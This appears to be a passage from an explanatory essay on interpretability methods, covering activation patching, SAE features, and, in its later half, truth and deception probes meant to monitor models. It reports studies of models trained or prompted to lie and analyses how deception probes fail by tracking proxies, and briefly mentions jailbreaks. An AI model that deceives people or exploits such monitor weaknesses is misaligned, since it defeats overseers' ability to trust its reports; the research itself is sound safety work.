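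Suppose a researcher proposes the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 as a feature and copies A's component along v into B. That component is (v·A)v = √2 v = (1, 1, 0), so B's activation becomes (1, 1, 0) and its output becomes 1, the same as A's. The patch produces this output by a route the model doesn't normally use, even though it looks like a complete success. It takes the difference from the entry that the model ignores and moves it into the dormant one, while the third entry stays at 0.

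Patching each entry separately reveals the mistake. Copying only A's first entry into B gives (2, 0, 0) and an output of 0. Copying only the second changes nothing, because that entry is 0 in both A and B. Copying only the third gives (0, 0, 1) and an output of 1.

With SAE features, researchers also have to separate the effect of their edit from the SAE's own errors. An SAE rebuilds an activation h as Dz, which leaves a reconstruction error e = h − Dz. If researchers change the feature strengths from z to z′ and replace h with Dz′, they also delete e. They can avoid this by adding the error back:

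h′ = Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z)

For example, suppose one entry of the activation is 10, the SAE rebuilds it as 9, and a feature contributes 4 of that. Removing the feature and using the edited reconstruction gives 5, but only 4 of the 5 units lost came from the feature. The other unit is the SAE's reconstruction error, and adding it back gives 6. A simple check is to run the procedure without changing any feature. If the model's output changes at all, the procedure itself is affecting the model's behavior.

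Adding the error back can still leave an activation that the model would never produce. Researchers can reduce this risk by using feature strengths from real inputs. They should also try random edits of the same size, because a large enough edit in almost any direction may change the output.

An edit with no effect doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature, because another part of the model may take over. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mice. Neurons on both sides of a mouse's brain become active while it prepares a movement. When Li and colleagues (2016) briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to move. Each side had been able to help restore the other. Language models can also compensate when researchers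 remove attention heads, though how much they compensate varies with the input.

The opposite mistake is to infer what a brain region does from the immediate effect of silencing it. Temporarily silencing one region immediately stops a zebra finch from singing, but a finch with permanent damage to the same region soon recovers its song. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disrupts the circuits that receive signals from the region. They recommend predicting which later quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave unchanged.

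People also often draw stronger conclusions from a successful intervention than it supports. Joshi and colleagues point out that making a model refuse more requests by changing one layer doesn't show that researchers have found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the intervention will work against new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply when it should refuse. A change that would have stopped one jailbreak might not stop another.

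### Is the feature the model's own unit?

Suppose a layer encodes temperature T and rainfall R, and researchers propose the direction for T + R as a feature. The direction tracks a real quantity, and pushing the activation along it makes the model write more about both heat waves and floods. That direction could still be the wrong feature to propose, because later layers might use temperature and rainfall separately.

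To test whether later layers use temperature (T) and rainfall (R) separately or use only their sum, we could raise T by one unit and lower R by one unit, which leaves T + R unchanged. If later layers use only the sum, perhaps to predict the word "muggy", the output should stay the same. If they use temperature and rainfall separately, the model should write more about heat and less about floods. The test needs an edit that would have different effects in these two cases, because the information is present and used in both.

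Hu and colleagues argue that researchers should treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis, which they can test by looking at larger and smaller units. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, Rigotti and colleagues (2013) could still read information about a task from the activity of many neurons after they excluded the neurons that individually responded to that information. A researcher who studied only the selective neurons would have missed some of the organization.

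An interpretable SAE dictionary isn't enough to show what a feature represents, since other dictionaries might describe the same activations equally well. Researchers also need inputs that can distinguish between the candidates. Joshi and colleagues compare this to telling apart two iron filings, only one of which is magnetized. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, if mood and topic always change together in a set of texts, adding more texts like them won't show whether a model has separate units for mood and topic.

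Williams and colleagues question whether a network has a single true set of units. A biologist can treat a neuron's firing as one step for some purposes, but for others needs to explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels. Finding the channels doesn't refute the claim that the neuron is a unit. Similarly, a feature can be a real unit even if it has smaller parts. A rival description at the same level of detail would count against the claim that the feature is a unit if it better predicted how changes to the model affect its behavior.

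### Does the feature reveal something new about the world?

A model trained on proteins, genomes or medical scans may contain a feature that matches nothing experts already know. The feature could be a discovery, or a quirk of the model or its data. The first three tests can't show which, because they only examine the model. Hu and colleagues point out that a model can predict its data with computations quite different from the processes that produced the data. The transformer that predicted orbits without Newton's law is an example. Hu and colleagues therefore treat a mechanism found in a model as a hypothesis about the world, which needs independent evidence.

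Suppose a feature in a protein model is active on proteins that bind zinc, and also on 20 proteins whose function nobody knows. This suggests that the 20 bind zinc too, which a laboratory can check. The laboratory should also test 20 other proteins that resemble the known zinc binders just as closely but don't activate the feature. If 15 of the first group and 3 of the second bind zinc, the feature provides information about zinc binding that similarity alone doesn't. If the numbers are 15 and 14, the feature adds almost nothing to what similarity provides, even though most of the predictions based on it were correct.

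Turning the feature up can't replace this experiment, because it shows only what the model would predict about a protein. The same caution applies to medical models. A feature that seems to detect an early sign of a disease might instead respond to the type of scanner one hospital uses for its sickest patients. The researchers would need to test it at hospitals that use the same scanners for sick and healthy patients.

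Joshi and colleagues cite some encouraging evidence from chess, a 2023 study by Schut and colleagues in which concepts that researchers had interpreted from a model helped grandmasters improve. This improvement is evidence from outside the model that the concepts are useful for playing chess.

### When a missing quantity counts against a feature

The lack of a matching real-world quantity counts against some claims about a feature but not others. If the complaint feature doesn't follow complaints, the claim that it tracks them is false. If the unknown proteins don't bind zinc, the proposed discovery is wrong. In both cases, the feature itself may still be real.

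A feature that matches no real-world quantity may still be used by the model and may still be one of the model's units. The carried 1 in an addition is useful, although it matches nothing outside the calculation. The red–green axis also passed most of Cicerone and colleagues' tests, although it has no physical counterpart.

It also matters whether researchers have tested a specific quantity or have only failed to think of one. Failing to think of one is weak evidence that the feature tracks nothing, because they may not have tried the right quantity. But people who say that a feature tracks something still need an independent measure of the kind Hardin wanted for hue. Otherwise, they can answer any failed test by naming another quantity.

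Sometimes a feature's purpose requires it to track a particular quantity. For example, a feature meant to detect lies is a bad detector if it responds to fiction, even if it is stable and the model uses it heavily.

### Truth and deception probes

Truth probes are linear probes that researchers fit to predict whether a statement is true. Deception probes are supposed to detect when a model is lying or otherwise misleading someone. Researchers hope to use both to monitor models whose answers they can't check directly.

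Falsehood, lying and deception are easy to confuse. As Williams and colleagues explain, philosophers usually define lying as asserting something you don't believe, and deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief. Novelists and people who make honest mistakes write false sentences without lying, and a footballer's feint deceives without asserting anything. People also disagree about whether language models have beliefs or intentions. A probe that perfectly separates true sentences from false ones might therefore still be a poor lie detector.

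Researchers usually evaluate these probes by AUROC. For a truth probe, this is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

A probe that works on simple statements can get negated ones backwards. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements were nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0. These layers may encode whether the words belong together. "Paris" and "France" belong together in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", but only the first sentence is true. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds of statement well.

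Other studies disagree about how serious the problem is. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success with negation depends more on the model than on the probe. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that negation did not hurt its probes, but that they performed worse as rewording made statements less predictable to the model. Differences between the models and layers might explain some of the disagreement.

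Probes also often fail when the task changes. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that the truth directions from different tasks were nearly perpendicular and that probes generally did poorly on new tasks. This doesn't prove the model has no general truth direction, because a probe trained on one task might have learned a proxy. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on, but one scored only about 0.28 on other types of truth. A probe trained on all the types together did well on each, so there was a direction that worked for all of them. A harder test would be a type missing from the training data.

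Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows clearly how a proxy can produce this pattern. A model is told a secret bit, either 0 or 1. It should tell the truth to an ally and lie to a rival:

| Secret bit | Who asks | Truth | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ally | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Ally | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | Rival | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Rival | 1 | 0 |

The truth and the prescribed answer always agree in conversations with allies and always disagree in conversations with rivals. A probe trained only on the ally conversations could therefore be tracking either one. The complaint example had the same problem, but with 95% agreement instead of 100%.

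Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies scored an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

The layer must contain more direct information about the secret bit than the prescribed answer and the asker's identity provide. To recover the bit from those two alone, the second probe would have had to keep the answer for an ally and reverse it for a rival. A linear probe can't do that, as with the black and white discs in Othello.

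The experiment has limits. The secret bit appears in the prompt, so the probe may be detecting a stored copy of it rather than anything like a belief. The more successful probe also had about twice as many training examples. Jayabahu did not test whether the model uses the information.

Training a probe only on conversations with allies doesn't always produce a reversed probe. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the secret bit was, and probes trained on their conversations with allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 with rivals. More than one quantity fit the training data, so perfect accuracy on allies could not show which one the probe would follow.

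von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight existing probes on models that were playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or an astronomer who thinks the sun goes around the earth. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. In the basic version of the test, the false answers always came with instructions to play a character and the true ones never did, so a probe could succeed just by recognizing the instructions. The researchers therefore also placed true and false answers after the same instructions. Many of the probes failed, particularly on this version.

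To find out what the probes were following, von Klinski and colleagues separated truth from three likely proxies:

- **Likelihood:** Earlier examples in the prompt rewarded false answers, so the model was more likely to give a false answer next.
- **A character's belief:** The instructions said, for example, that a character named Nora privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to say so.
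- **Obedience:** The model had to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke this rule and the false one, "[11]", followed it.

Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these tests. The researchers then trained a new probe on elementary facts, including answers that conflicted with instructions, and it passed all three. This result is good evidence that better training data helps. But they designed the probe after finding these weaknesses, so testing it against a proxy that nobody had considered would be a stronger test.

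A probe that follows Nora's beliefs may still track something real, namely what a character believes. But it fails here because its users want to know whether the statement contradicts what the assistant would normally say.

Researchers who test a probe only on short prompts can also miss changes that happen over a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that a model could represent a statement as factual at the beginning of a conversation and as non-factual at the end. The changes mostly affected statements relevant to the conversation, while general knowledge stayed fairly stable.

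Transcripts often contain surface clues to deception, and a deception probe may detect those clues rather than the deception itself. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) describes tests of existing probes on honest text that had some of the surface features of deception. The probes often raised false alarms, for example when a model was being sarcastic or reciting something.

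*AgentDecept* (2026) reports a better result for agents under pressure, where a probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. However, the agents were Gemini models, and the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed their transcripts. The probe had no access to Gemini's internal states, so it must have relied on evidence in the transcripts. Such a probe can be useful for auditing, but this result isn't evidence that a probe can detect a lie that leaves no trace in the text.

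*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes can catch deception that a model doesn't put into words, and it includes a more suitable test. The researchers kept only multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way 10 times out of 10. They then used a hint to pressure the model into changing its answer, and excluded questions where the response mentioned an answer key. The transcript alone doesn't show which answer the model would have given without the pressure, so a probe that succeeds on these questions needs information from the model's activations.

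Even a probe that tracks deception fairly well may miss most of it in practice. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* caught 56.8% of the deceptive transcripts when the researchers allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when they allowed 1%. AUROC doesn't reflect this drop because it averages over all thresholds, including ones with far too many false alarms to be useful.

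There may also be no single quantity for a deception probe to track. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) improved the average AUROC by 0.032 with one universal probe, and by 0.108 when they chose the best probe for each type of deception. They chose those probes after seeing the results, so 0.108 is a best case, although their tests on synthetic data suggest that it is achievable when the type is known in advance. They advise organizations to decide which kinds of deception concern them and to use a probe for each.

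*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) examines whether a model knows an answer, which is easier to check than its intentions because researchers can ask it the question under ordinary conditions. A model that plays an ignorant character could mislead people even if the character isn't lying, so the researchers wrote a denial for the model and compared its activations on questions whose answers it knew with its activations on questions that nobody can answer. They used the difference to detect lies.

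Someone who wants to stop a model from lying by changing the direction a probe reads needs to show that the model uses that direction, but this isn't necessary for monitoring alone. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) found that being able to detect deception doesn't always mean being able to control it, so a probe that passes every tracking test may still be useless for making a model honest.
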